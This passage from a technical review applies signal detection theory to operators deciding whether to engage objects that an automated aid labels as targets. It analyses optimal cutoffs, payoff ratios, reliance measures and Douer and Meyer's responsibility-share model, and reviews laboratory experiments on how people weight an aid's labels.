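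Mistaken attacks also become more frequent at first. The operator with a d' of 2 approves 2.1% of the aid's false alarms, four times the rate of the operator with a d' of 1, who makes few mistakes only by rarely firing. Someone who judged a new sensor only by the number of non-targets attacked might conclude that it had made performance worse.

The gaps between the cutoffs are still 3.44 for a d' of 1 and 0.86 for a d' of 4, because the payoffs cancel. But the label now determines the weakest operator's decision for only 2% of objects, compared with 82% at a payoff ratio of 2/3. The label's influence also no longer falls steadily with ability, since it is greater for an operator with a d' of 2 than for one with a d' of 1. Douer and Meyer's proof that better operators depend less on the aid does not cover this case, because they assume that the operator and the designers share the same payoffs.

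The payoff ratio matters most for operators who discriminate poorly. Raising it from 2/3 to 20 multiplies both criteria by 30, which moves each cutoff up by ln 30 / d', or 3.4 / d'. Approval of correct "target" labels then falls from 97% to 6% for the operator with a d' of 1, but only from 99% to 93% for the operator with a d' of 4. Two skilled operators who disagree about the value of a civilian life will therefore still make the same decision about most objects, but two unskilled operators may disagree about nearly everything the aid labels "target".

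The reverse happens when a miss is far worse than a false engagement, as it might be for a ship's crew facing a possible incoming missile. At a payoff ratio of 1/20, both cutoffs lie below the midpoint and rise with d', so operators should engage less often as their discrimination improves. An operator with a d' of 1 should engage about half of the non-targets that the aid has correctly labelled "non-target", and an operator with a d' of 4 should engage 3% of them.

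### The two extremes

As d' approaches zero, ln β / d' grows without limit, and each cutoff moves off one end of the scale. The operator's observations no longer carry any information, so the decision depends only on the label and the payoffs. With this aid and a base rate of 0.2, there are three possible policies:

- If the payoff ratio is below 0.08, the operator should engage everything, because even the 8% chance of a target after "non-target" is enough.
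- Between 0.08 and about 2.6, the operator should follow the label.
- Above about 2.6, the operator should never engage, because a 72% chance of a target after "target" is too low.

Douer and Meyer prove that an operator whose sensitivity is negligible compared with the aid's will follow the aid if both have the same payoffs. If their payoffs differ, an operator who cannot distinguish targets from non-targets may be right to ignore the aid. At a payoff ratio of 9, for example, the aid is worthless to this operator. It could become useful if the designers raised its threshold so that it labeled an object a target only when the object was more than 90% likely to be one.

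At the other extreme, where the operator can tell targets from non-targets almost perfectly, both cutoffs approach the midpoint. The label, the base rate and the payoff ratio stop affecting the decision, because the operator no longer needs to decide which kind of error would be worse. At a d' of 4 these factors still matter. An operator who ignored the label and used the midpoint for every object would have a loss of about 17, compared with 10 under the best policy.

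### When discrimination falls

Fatigue, smoke and darkness all reduce d', and the formula then requires the cutoffs to move apart again. At a payoff ratio of 2/3, an operator whose d' drops from 3 to 1 should lower the cutoff after "target" from −0.45 to −1.34 and raise the cutoff after "non-target" from 0.70 to 2.10, which amounts to leaving most of the decisions to the aid.

Operators can make that adjustment only if they notice that they are seeing less well. Suppose that fog brings the two evidence distributions closer together around the same midpoint, but the operator keeps the old cutoffs. Of 1,000 objects, the operator now engages 112 non-targets, compared with 18 in clear weather and 47 in fog with properly adjusted cutoffs. The aid had correctly labelled most of those 112 "non-target", but the operator overruled it. The loss rises to 134, compared with 97 for the aid alone. The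 human check does harm here because the operator still overrules the aid as readily as was justified in clear weather.

The opposite mistake adds less to the loss. If a new sensor raises the operator's d' from 1 to 3 but the operator keeps the old, widely separated cutoffs, the loss falls from 94 to 61. With the right cutoffs, it would fall to 29. About half the benefit of the sensor therefore depends on the operator learning to overrule the aid more often, which is a reason to retrain operators when their equipment improves.

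Douer and Meyer's model assumes that the operator's sensitivity is constant, and they designed their 2019 experiment to suit that assumption. Participants made 50 practice decisions with each aid and then another 50 that counted, few enough to avoid fatigue. The results therefore cannot show how operators make decisions late in a long shift.

*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) models decisions in which conditions change over time, using causation strength, a measure of how far one factor brings about another. Saad and Meyer applied the model to a yes-or-no classification task. They found that an aid needs high sensitivity to have much influence on the operator, but that even a very sensitive aid is unlikely to sway an operator who is also highly sensitive. Because a major influence requires a particular combination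 of the two sensitivities, a change in the operator's ability, from fatigue or other causes, can alter both the aid's influence and the operator's causal responsibility for the outcome. They call this a "responsibility cliff" and argue that designers and regulators should take it into account.

In the running example, the share of objects that the label decides also rises steeply over part of the range. When the operator's d' falls from 4 to 3, the share rises by 9 percentage points, from 5% to 14%. When d' falls from 2 to 1, it rises by 44 points, from 38% to 82%. An operator who exercises real judgement at the start of a shift could therefore be doing little more than confirming labels by the end of it, even with the same authority, screen and instructions. A test of the system with rested operators in good light would not reveal the change.

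The effect of a decline in the operator's discrimination depends on the payoffs. At a payoff ratio of 20, a fall in d' from 2 to 1 reduces the number of targets engaged from 70 to 8 per 1,000 objects. If fatigue causes that fall, an operator who follows the best policy almost stops firing, however the aid labels the objects.

*Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants made a series of linked decisions with an automated aid. They largely followed the rules that a model of good decision-making prescribes, but they relied on their own beliefs about the aid's accuracy, which were sometimes wrong. They also mostly made up their minds at the first stage. If operators in the field do the same, they may keep using a cutoff that suited their first clear look at an object after the view has deteriorated.

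## How reliance on the aid is measured, and what misplaced reliance costs

Operators may give an aid's labels too much or too little weight because they misjudge its accuracy or keep cutoffs that no longer suit what they can see. Researchers study this with three measures. The gap ratio compares the distance between an operator's two cutoffs with the best distance. Effective sensitivity measures how well the operator and the aid discriminate together. The responsibility share measures how much of the operator's decision remains uncertain to someone who knows the label.

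### The gap ratio

Meyer and Kuchar measure reliance as the difference between an operator's ln β values after the two labels, divided by the best difference. Dividing the operator's cutoff gap by the best gap gives the same ratio, because the operator's d' cancels. A ratio of 1 means that the operator gives the label the weight its accuracy warrants. A ratio below 1 indicates disuse, and at 0 the operator ignores the label. A ratio above 1 indicates automation bias.

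In the running example, the best gap between cutoffs for an operator with a d' of 2 is 1.72. An operator with cutoffs of 0 and 0.86 has half that gap, so the ratio is 0.5. Someone who gives both labels half their proper weight treats a "target" label as multiplying the odds of a target by about 3, when it should multiply them by 10.

Estimating the ratio requires many decisions, because the cutoff must be calculated separately for each label and a good aid makes few errors. Among 50 objects in the running example, the aid labels about three targets "non-target". With three such targets, the operator's hit rate after that label can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, and the z-scores of 0 and 1 are infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) addresses the same problem in tests of how well people catch errors in AI-assisted work. It recommends adding one half to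 the number of hits and one to the number of trials, and combining several tasks.

### Responses to an alert and to its absence

An operator can trust one label more than the other, and the gap ratio does not show this. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students do a simulated production task with a warning light. They partly adjusted to how accurate the warnings were, but kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions: compliance, which is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance, which is not acting when it gives none. For a weapon operator, compliance means engaging after "target", and reliance means holding fire after "non-target". Elsewhere in this text, "reliance on the aid" covers responses to both labels.

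Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measure both from the cutoff a person uses without the aid:

- compliance = unaided cutoff − cutoff after an alert
- reliance = cutoff after no alert − unaided cutoff.

For the operator with a d' of 2, the best values are 0.49 − (−0.67) = 1.16 for compliance and 1.05 − 0.49 = 0.56 for reliance, which add up to the gap of 1.72. If an operator swaps these values, with a compliance of 0.56 and a reliance of 1.16, the gap ratio is still 1, but the cutoffs become −0.07 and 1.65. This operator engages 135 of the 200 targets instead of 162, and the loss rises from 62 to 74.

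The unaided cutoff has to come from a separate set of decisions made without the aid. Douer and Meyer suggest measuring from zero instead. That worked in their 2019 experiment because the best unaided cutoff there was zero. In the running example it is 0.49, so an operator who ignored the aid completely would appear to have a reliance of 0.49 and a compliance of −0.49.

These measures describe behaviour but not its cause. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* counts this as an advantage, because researchers can observe compliance and reliance without inferring a mental state such as trust. But an operator with a low gap ratio may distrust the aid, may never have learned its error rates, or may overrate their own eyesight, and each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

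Whether someone follows an aid too readily also depends on the payoffs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats the AI's errors as the signal to detect and defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. By that definition, an operator with a d' of 2 who approves 37% of the aid's false alarms is behaving correctly at a payoff ratio of 2/3. At a ratio of 9, the same operator should approve only 5%, so approving 37% would be over-reliance.

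### Effective sensitivity

Effective sensitivity is the d' of a single detector that would perform as well as the operator and the aid together. Researchers calculate it from the pair's overall hit and false engagement rates, as they would for one person. The pair in the running example engages 81% of targets and 4% of non-targets, which gives an effective sensitivity of 2.58, compared with 2 for the operator or the aid alone.

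How high it could go depends on what the aid reports. Suppose that the aid passes on its score instead of a label, and that its evidence is independent of the operator's once the true nature of the object is known. The best way to combine the two scores is to multiply each by the d' of its source and add them. The average sums for targets and non-targets then lie d'H² + d'A² apart, where H stands for the human and A for the aid, and the standard deviation of the sum is the square root of that amount. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives the ceiling:

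√(d'H² + d'A²).

For two detectors with a d' of 2, this is 2.83. A label discards the strength of the aid's evidence, so a pair with a yes-or-no aid cannot reach the ceiling. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best effective sensitivity for many combinations of operator and aid, adjusting the aid's threshold each time to help the pair most. They found that this formula fits the results closely:

√(d'H² + d'A² − 0.3 × d'H × d'A).

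When the operator and the aid both have a d' of 1, the best effective sensitivity is about 1.3. If the aid's d' is 2 instead, the best is about 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing to what the aid achieves alone. If the aid's d' is 0.5, the best is about 1.08.

The formula is an approximation and gives 2.10 for the second of these pairs. It also fails when one detector is less than 0.3 times as sensitive as the other, because it then gives the pair a lower sensitivity than the better detector has alone. Under the best policy, the pair can never do worse than the better detector, since the operator could ignore the weaker one. Douer and Meyer print the last term with both sensitivities squared, which appears to be a misprint. For two detectors with a d' of 2.3, the squared version gives about 1.5, but they report 3.0 as the best value, which agrees with the formula above.

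The gain is largest when the two detectors are about equally good. The ceiling formula adds the squares of their d' values, so a detector with half the d' of the other contributes only a quarter as much. Two equal detectors together can improve on either one by 41%, but if one has twice the d' of the other, the pair can improve on the better one by only 12%. With a yes-or-no aid, the corresponding gains in Meyer and Kuchar's results are about 30% and 3%.

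Replacing the aid's label with a score would also help. In the running example, an operator who combined the score perfectly with their own evidence would have a loss of 49, compared with 62 with the label. But people may combine scores imperfectly, as the radiologists did when they double-counted an AI's probabilities.

Effective sensitivity does not measure whether the pair's policy suits the payoffs. The operator who reverses compliance and reliance has an effective sensitivity of 2.60, slightly higher than the 2.58 of the best policy, but a loss of 74 rather than 62. That operator discriminates just as well but is too cautious for a payoff ratio of 2/3.

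### What misplaced trust costs

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the effect of a gap ratio other than 1. The table applies their method to the weapon example. It starts from the best unaided cutoff and gives both labels the same multiple of their proper weight. In each row, the better of the two detectors has a d' of 2 and would have a loss of 97 if used alone.

| Operator's d' and aid's d' | Loss at gap ratio 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
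|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 97 | 70 | 62 | 76 | 89 |
| 1 and 2 | 174 | 110 | 94 | 97 | 97 |
| 2 and 1 | 97 | 91 | 89 | 96 | 108 |

When the operator and the aid are equally good, the operator can trust the aid far too much or far too little and the pair will still outperform either one alone. For example, an operator who gives the aid's label half its proper weight keeps most of the benefit.

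A weak operator with a better aid has much less room to underweight the aid's label. If the operator gives the label half its proper weight, the loss is 110, and the armed force would do better to remove the operator and let the aid decide. The operator has to give the label about three quarters of its proper weight to match the aid alone. Too much trust adds almost nothing to the loss, because the operator then follows the better detector. With a weak aid, the risk is trusting it too much. An operator who gives its label three times the proper weight has a loss of 108, and would have done better without the aid.

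Meyer and Kuchar conclude that designers should be wary of pairing an operator and an aid of very different ability, because the possible gain is small and a modest error in trust can turn it into a loss. Wiczorek and Meyer cite several experiments in which people working with an alarm discriminated less well than the alarm alone. Meyer and Kuchar add that designers should not rely on their analysis alone, because an aid may also save effort or help an operator understand the wider situation.

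An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad can do worse with an aid than either would do alone. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) gives an example in which the aid is right 70% of the time and its user 60%. The user accepts half of the advice regardless of whether it is good. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left and is right only 40% of the time. Together they are right 55% of the time (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40%).

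If the user accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, accuracy rises to 66%, still below the aid's 70%. On these assumptions, the user would have to accept about 78% of the good advice and reject about 78% of the bad to match the aid. Lehner and colleagues think it unwise to assume that a less accurate person can spot a more accurate aid's mistakes. Under signal detection theory, an operator might be able to do so if they have evidence the aid lacks. Without such evidence, checking the advice only uses up time.

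### The responsibility share

The gap ratio and effective sensitivity both measure how well an operator uses the aid. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model instead measures causal responsibility, meaning how much the operator actually contributes to the outcome. Douer and Meyer distinguish this from the duties that come with a role and from legal and moral responsibility, which the model does not measure.

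It does so with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all of them, in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a decision that goes one way 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Let X be the operator's decision to engage or abort, and let Y be the aid's label. The responsibility share is

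H(X|Y) / H(X),

where H(X) is the entropy of the decision (H no longer stands for the hit rate) and H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains once the label is known. If the operator always follows the label, nothing remains and the share is 0. If the label says nothing about the decision, the share is 1.

For the operator with a d' of 2 in the running example, the calculation goes as follows:

- The operator engages 19.7% of all objects, so H(X) is 0.716 bits.
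- The aid labels 19.3% of objects "target". The operator engages 79% of these, which leaves 0.743 bits.
- The aid labels the other 80.7% "non-target". The operator engages 5.5% of these, which leaves 0.308 bits.
- H(X|Y) is therefore 0.193 × 0.743 + 0.807 × 0.308 = 0.392 bits, and the share is 0.392 / 0.716 = 0.55.

Douer and Meyer calculated the share for sensitivities between 0.6 and 3, using the same base rate and payoff ratio. It falls below 20% when the aid is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when the aid is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, it is 40–60% if both discriminate well and 60–80% if both discriminate poorly, since a poor aid gives the operator little reason to change a decision. In their laboratory tests, the measured shares were mostly close to the predictions.

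### When the operator and the designers want different things

These results assume that the operator and the aid's designers place the same values on the outcomes. If they don't, the aid assigns labels by a policy the operator does not share, and a rational operator may rely less on even an excellent aid. Douer and Meyer examined an aid three times as sensitive as its operator. The operator's share was under 10% when the two had similar response criteria, but rose to 40–50% when the operator's criterion was more than ten times larger or smaller than the aid's. The effect was stronger when the aid was only one and a half times as sensitive as the operator. The difference in criteria hardly mattered when the operator was three times as sensitive as the aid, because the operator's share was very high anyway.

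A higher share need not mean that the operator is exercising finer judgement. In the running example, an operator with a d' of 1 has a share of 0.20 when their payoff ratio is 2/3, and 0.71 when it is raised to 20 and the aid stays the same. At the higher ratio the operator engages only about nine objects in 1,000, so the decision has 0.07 bits of entropy, and the 0.71 is a share of that small total.

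If the operator refused every engagement, H(X) would be zero and the share would be undefined, even though the operator had overruled every "target" label. The measure depends on variation in the operator's decisions, and always holding fire produces none, however much it changes the outcome.

### Agreement and influence

Douer and Meyer offer proofs of two propositions for operators and designers with the same payoffs. The first is that the share rises with the operator's sensitivity and falls with the aid's. The second is that the share tends to 0 as the aid's sensitivity outgrows the operator's, and to 1 as the operator's outgrows the aid's. The limit of 1 does not hold in general.

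One can test this measure by keeping the aid's d' at 2 and letting the operator improve. An operator who never makes a mistake engages all 200 targets in every 1,000 objects and nothing else, so H(X), the uncertainty about whether the operator engages an object, is 0.722 bits. Of the objects the aid labels "target", 72% are targets and the operator engages those, which leaves 0.858 bits of uncertainty. Of the objects it labels "non-target", 7.6% are targets and the operator engages those too, which leaves 0.387 bits. The weighted average is 0.478 bits, so the share of H(X) that remains once the label is known is 0.478 / 0.722 = 0.66. The share stops at about 0.66 even though this operator does not need the aid.

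The table compares operators who follow the best policy with operators who never see the label. The last column repeats the share of objects whose outcome depends on the label, which is 0 for operators who never see it.

| Operator's d' | Responsibility share, best policy | Responsibility share, label never seen | Objects decided by the label, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 82% |
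| 2 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 5% |
| Never wrong | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0% |

Operators who never see the aid's label make every decision themselves, so their responsibility share should always be 1. Instead, it falls as they get better at identifying targets. A good operator and a good aid tend to identify the same objects as targets, so the aid's label predicts the operator's decision even if the operator has never seen it. The responsibility share counts this agreement as the aid's influence.

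The error is in one step of Douer and Meyer's proof. They reason that an operator who relies on their own evidence makes decisions that are independent of the aid's label. Under their assumptions, the decisions and the label are independent only once it is known whether the object is a target. Across all objects they are correlated, because both depend on what the object is.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) note in *Quantifying causal influences* that two variables with a common cause can share information without either affecting the other. They argue that a measure of causal strength should reflect the effect of cutting the link between the variables. The last column of the table is closer to such a measure, because it gives the share of decisions that reversing the label would change. An experimenter could estimate this share by reversing labels at random.

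The highest share an operator can reach depends on the aid. At this base rate, and with the aid's threshold set for the same payoffs, an operator who is never wrong has a share of 0.92 with an aid whose d' is 1 and 0.38 with an aid whose d' is 3. The share does approach 1 if the operator's sensitivity stays fixed while the aid's falls towards zero. That probably explains why Douer and Meyer's graphs appear to support the proposition. The graphs stop at a d' of 3, so any aid with less than a third of the operator's sensitivity has a d' below 1.

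### How much a human in the loop contributes

Douer and Meyer conclude that even an operator with the final say may contribute little to the outcome. They argue that requiring a human in the loop can therefore be misleading, because it gives someone a duty without much influence. That person may then take the blame for the system's failures, becoming what M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Douer and Meyer expect that as aids improve, the choice will be between removing the operator, limiting the automation, and keeping people in the loop mainly to satisfy regulations.

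The conclusion holds for weak operators and does not depend on entropy. An operator with a d' of 1 lowers the aid's loss only from 97 to 94, so the share of 0.20 reflects the operator's small contribution. For strong operators, a low share can be badly misleading. When the aid's d' is 3, an operator who is never wrong has a share of only 0.38 but reduces the loss from 42 to zero.

The share can also be high when the operator contributes nothing useful, because it measures how far decisions vary independently of the label, and random variation counts as much as good judgement. An operator who ignores the aid and tosses a coin for every object has a share of 1, since the label does not help to predict the toss.

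Rare vetoes hardly affect the share. Suppose an operator overrides only one label in 1,000, stopping an attack on a crowded bus that the aid had labelled "target". The share is about 0.01. It would be the same if the operator had stopped an attack on a real target or an empty truck, because entropy depends on how often something happens and not on what is at stake. If the operator is there to prevent a few disastrous mistakes, the average contribution over all objects is the wrong measure. One would need to know how often the aid makes such mistakes and how many the operator catches.

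A small causal contribution also does not settle who is accountable. A commander can have a legal duty to check a target whether or not the check usually changes anything. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that tracing AI's influence on a piece of work cannot by itself determine who is responsible when the result causes harm. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) report general agreement that moral responsibility involves intention and knowledge as well as causation. They object to measures that assign more blame to whoever contributed more, because a larger contribution is not in itself a fault.

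Qi and colleagues instead ask whether a person working alone would have made the same mistake. In the running example, the operator with a d' of 2 makes 20 mistaken attacks on objects the aid has labelled "target". By that test, the label accounts for about 16 of them, but the aid also prevents about 36 mistaken attacks on objects it has labelled "non-target".

The comparison identifies which errors the aid caused, but not who should be held responsible for them. Qi and colleagues assign responsibility for avoidable errors to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism that refers cases to a person. Their scheme is for systems in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers only the rest, so it does not apply directly to a weapon whose operator decides every case.

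### Judging a single engagement

Investigators usually have to judge a single event, and an average over many decisions is of little help with that. Douer and Meyer therefore proposed two further measures in 2023. One estimates how much of the information behind a particular decision came from the operator. It compares three probabilities that the object is a target: one based on the label alone, one on the operator's observation alone, and one on both. The closer the combined probability is to the one based on the operator's observation alone, the larger the operator's share.

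Douer and Meyer's worked example is the operator described earlier, with a d' of 1.5, whose observation contradicts a "target" label. The probability that the object is a target is 72% based on the label alone, about 1% based on the operator's observation alone, and 8% based on both. Douer and Meyer compare these estimates using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The combined estimate is 0.58 from the label's estimate and 0.16 from the operator's, so the operator's share of the information is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or 79%. The responsibility share for the same operator and aid, averaged over all objects, is about 0.42, so an operator with a modest average influence can still provide most of the information behind a particular veto.

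The other measure is how reasonable the action was, given what the operator knew. In the example, the object is a target, and the operator misses it by rejecting it. But with an 8% chance of a target, the expected value was 7.6 points for rejecting and −8.4 for engaging. Douer and Meyer therefore rate rejecting as fully reasonable, despite the miss, and engaging as almost entirely unreasonable.

The rating depends on the units of the payoffs because it is calculated from the exponentials of the expected values. Dividing every payoff in the example by 100 leaves the best decision unchanged but raises the rating for engaging from nearly 0 to 85%. Deaths and missed targets have no natural unit, so an investigator can trust the ranking of the two actions more than the exact rating.

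Both measures also require an estimate of what the operator saw at the time, so an investigator cannot calculate either from the aid's label and the operator's decision alone.

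## Laboratory experiments on where people put their cutoffs

Laboratory researchers control what each participant sees and can compare the cutoffs people use with the best ones. In most experiments, people with an aid moved their cutoffs in the right direction after each label, but not far enough. Psychologists first noticed this habit in people working without an aid.

### Sluggish beta

People consider both base rates and payoffs when they choose a threshold. But they set it too low when the best value is high and too high when the best value is low, as Botzer, Meyer and colleagues explain in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar list reports of it from early psychology experiments, factory inspection and the reading of dental X-rays.

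In 1981, Healy and Kubovy showed people a number and asked whether it was the height of a man or a woman. The researchers made either the base rates or the payoffs unequal, and in both cases the participants set their criteria between the best value and 1. The best value was the same in both cases, but participants came closer to it when the base rates were unequal.

When non-targets outnumber targets, the best β is usually above 1, so an operator who adjusts the cutoff too little fires too readily. The table shows the results per 1,000 objects for an unaided operator with a d' of 2 who moves the cutoff only halfway from the midpoint to its best position.

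| Base rate and payoff ratio | Best cutoff | Halfway cutoff | Non-targets engaged (best, halfway) | Loss (best, halfway) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2/3 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 54, 85 | 97, 102 |
| 0.05 and 2/3 | 1.27 | 0.63 | 11, 49 | 38, 50 |
| 0.2 and 9 | 1.79 | 0.90 | 2, 23 | 176, 300 |

With the payoffs and base rate of the running example, the halfway cutoff adds 31 mistaken attacks but also catches 16 more targets, so the loss hardly changes. The same habit increases the loss much more when targets are rare, or when the operator's commander considers mistaken attacks far worse than missed targets.

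### Why a misplaced cutoff can cost so little

Engaging an object at the best cutoff has the same expected value as leaving it alone. Moving the cutoff slightly therefore changes the expected value very little, and its curve is nearly flat at the peak. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, discussed this "flat maximum" in general terms and noted that researchers had already rediscovered it perhaps a dozen times. For a simple detection task with symmetrical payoffs, they calculated that placing the cutoff one standard deviation from the best position lowers the expected payoff by only about 10% or less. If a participant earns one cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the loss is at most about a tenth of a cent per decision.

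The curve is flat when d' is low, because moving the cutoff changes hits and false alarms by similar amounts, and when d' is high, because few objects have scores near the cutoff. It is steepest in between, and Winterfeldt and Edwards recommend a d' between 2 and 3 to experimenters who want payoffs to influence behaviour. In the running example, a cutoff half a standard deviation too low adds 12 to an unaided operator's loss if d' is 1, 20 if it is 2 and 9 if it is 4.

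A flat maximum could explain sluggish beta. Someone who adjusts a cutoff by trial and error will stop once further changes make no noticeable difference to the payoff, and on a flat curve that happens early. People do come closer to the best cutoff in tasks where the curve is steeper. But flatness does not explain why Healy and Kubovy's participants adjusted better to base rates than to payoffs. Winterfeldt and Edwards suggest that people also like to be right, so they may respond poorly to payoffs that make one kind of error worse than the other. An operator with that preference would give equal weight to missing a target and killing a civilian.

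Sluggish beta can still do harm despite the flat maximum. Winterfeldt and Edwards themselves point out that losing a small percentage of a very large stake is still a large loss. The curve is also flat only near its peak, and an operator who moves halfway towards a distant optimal cutoff is still far from that peak.

### Judging rectangles with a red or green light

Douer and Meyer tested aided decisions with 60 students at Tel Aviv University. Each student played a quality inspector who had to accept or reject items based on the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but the two distributions overlapped. An aid showed a red light when it classified an item as defective and a green light when it classified the item as intact. A defective item corresponds to a target, and rejecting an item corresponds to engaging it.

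The researchers set the overlap so that half the students had a d' of 1 and the other half a d' of 2.3. Every student worked with two aids, one at each of these d' values. Two-fifths of the items were defective. A correct decision earned one point, rejecting an intact item lost one, and accepting a defective item lost two. These payoffs give the same ratio of 2/3 as in the running example, but the best unaided β is 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 because the base rate is higher. The best unaided cutoff was therefore the midpoint, and both aids used it.

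The gap formula reproduces the best gaps that Douer and Meyer report. The odds ratio is 5.0 for the weaker aid and 49 for the stronger one, and their natural logarithms are 1.61 and 3.89. Dividing these logarithms by a d' of 1 gives best gaps of 1.6 and 3.9, and dividing them by a d' of 2.3 gives 0.7 and 1.7.

| Participant's d' and aid's d' | Cutoff gap (best, observed) | Effective sensitivity (best, observed) | Responsibility share (predicted, measured) |
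|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.6, 1.2 | 1.3, 1.1 | 69%, 77% |
| 1 and 2.3 | 3.9, 2.0 | 2.3, 2.0 | 12%, 46% |
| 2.3 and 1 | 0.7, 0.7 | 2.3, 2.1 | 87%, 85% |
| 2.3 and 2.3 | 1.7, 1.1 | 3.0, 2.6 | 47%, 60% |

The largest shortfall was among weak participants with the strong aid, whose average gap was about half the optimal size. Their effective sensitivity was 2.0, below the aid's 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. That would have earned an average of 35 points in 50 trials, compared with about 31 for an effective sensitivity of 2.0. They kept overruling an aid that was right more often than they were, which made their decisions worse and raised their responsibility share to almost four times the predicted value.

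Narrow gaps explain only part of the lost performance. When participant and aid both had a d' of 2.3, a gap of 1.1 centred on the midpoint should have given an effective sensitivity of 2.9, but participants reached 2.6. Strong participants with the weak aid had the right gap on average, but their effective sensitivity was 2.1, lower than the 2.3 they could have reached from the rectangles alone.

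Participants may have misjudged the lengths slightly, or their cutoffs may have drifted from trial to trial. Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated that drift could make a d' of 2.0 look like 1.4 while reducing the participant's payoff by less than 10%. The average gap could also hide differences between people. Douer and Meyer did not test participants without an aid, so their results cannot separate these causes from poor use of the label.

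With the strong aid, the observed gaps of 2.0 for weak participants and 1.1 for strong ones correspond to differences in ln β of 2.0 and 2.5. If strong participants could use all the information in the rectangles, they therefore gave the label more weight despite their narrower gap. The label warranted a difference of 3.9 for both groups. The label determined weak participants' responses more often, but their gap should have been much wider to make up for their poorer evidence.

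### An aid with a different threshold

In the second experiment, 30 students all had a d' of 1 and worked with two aids that both had a d' of 2.3. One aid used a criterion of 1, which suited the students' payoffs. The other used a criterion of 0.03, so it showed a red light for 99.6% of defective items but also for 65% of intact ones. Only about half of its red lights were correct, compared with 99% of its green ones.

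Douer and Meyer's model predicted a responsibility share of 12% with the matching aid and 73% with the other. The measured shares were 43% and 85%. As predicted, participants relied much less on the aid whose threshold did not suit them, although it discriminated just as well. With the matching aid, the results were close to those of the first experiment, including the effective sensitivity of 2.0.

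With the other aid, the best cutoffs were −0.4 after red and 4.6 after green. Participants used −0.1 and 0.6, so the gap between their cutoffs was 0.7 instead of 5.0. Their effective sensitivity was 1.0, no better than they could have achieved without an aid. The best cutoffs would have given 1.4.

Douer and Meyer argue that the gap is misleading here because it ignores how often each light appears. They note that red lights appeared in 80% of trials and that participants' cutoff after red was nearly right. But with the average cutoffs, participants would lose nearly four points in every 50 trials compared with the best policy, and about three of those points would be lost after the rare green lights. Participants with a cutoff of 0.6 would reject about one in seven of the intact items that the aid had correctly passed. An operator who did the same would attack objects that a very cautious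 aid had cleared.

Douer and Meyer think participants overestimated their own ability, but the questionnaires only partly support this. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants in the second experiment rated the matching aid's ability to tell the items apart at 5.9 and their own at 4.1. They knew the aid was better but still gave its label only about half the weight it deserved. They also had a fair idea of how much they contributed, since their ratings of their contribution rose and fell with the measured share.

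Another possibility is that they had not seen enough of the aid to trust it fully. They had to learn its accuracy from feedback, and the aid with the lower threshold showed only about 11 green lights in the 50 practice trials. A label that was right only 80% of the time would still be right 11 times in a row one time in twelve. Caution about the green light was therefore reasonable at first, even though it hurt their performance.

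### When people know how accurate the aid is

Bartlett and McCarley removed that uncertainty by telling participants that the aid was right 93% of the time (d' = 3). In three experiments, 113 people recruited at Flinders University in Australia judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. The dominant colour made up about 52% of the dots. The instructions described the images as mineral samples and the aid as a chemical test, which gave participants a reason to treat its evidence as separate from their own. Participants also made 100 decisions without the aid, so the researchers could measure each person's own sensitivity.

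The aid raised participants' d' by an average of 0.54. Bartlett and McCarley compared the d' that participants achieved with the predictions of seven rules for combining two judgments. The table shows how far each prediction was above or below the achieved d', with the three experiments pooled.

| Rule | How the person decides | Predicted d' minus observed d' |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds the aid's score to their own evidence, weighting each by its sensitivity | +1.00 |
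| Uniform weighting | Adds the two with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Best contingent cutoffs | Uses the best cutoff for each label | +0.69 |
| Either vote | Answers "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Follows whichever of the two is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

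Participants knew the aid's accuracy but again did worse than if they had simply copied it. Probability matching came closest to their overall performance, but it did not match their responses to each label. People who followed the aid 93% of the time would have answered much more differently after the two labels than the participants did. The participants' estimated cutoffs were −0.54 and 0.60, compared with best values of −1.19 and 1.19. The gap between their cutoffs was a little under half the best gap, about the same fraction as for Douer and Meyer's weak participants with the strong aid.

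In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, which in theory should have helped a great deal. Participants seem to have ignored the number, since the aid improved d' by 0.48 and 0.58 with it and by 0.55 without it. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that they may have wanted to save effort. A simple rule would have worked, such as siding with the aid in a disagreement only when its number was high. Graded warnings did help in some earlier experiments, so displaying a score can be useful, but designers cannot assume that operators will use it.

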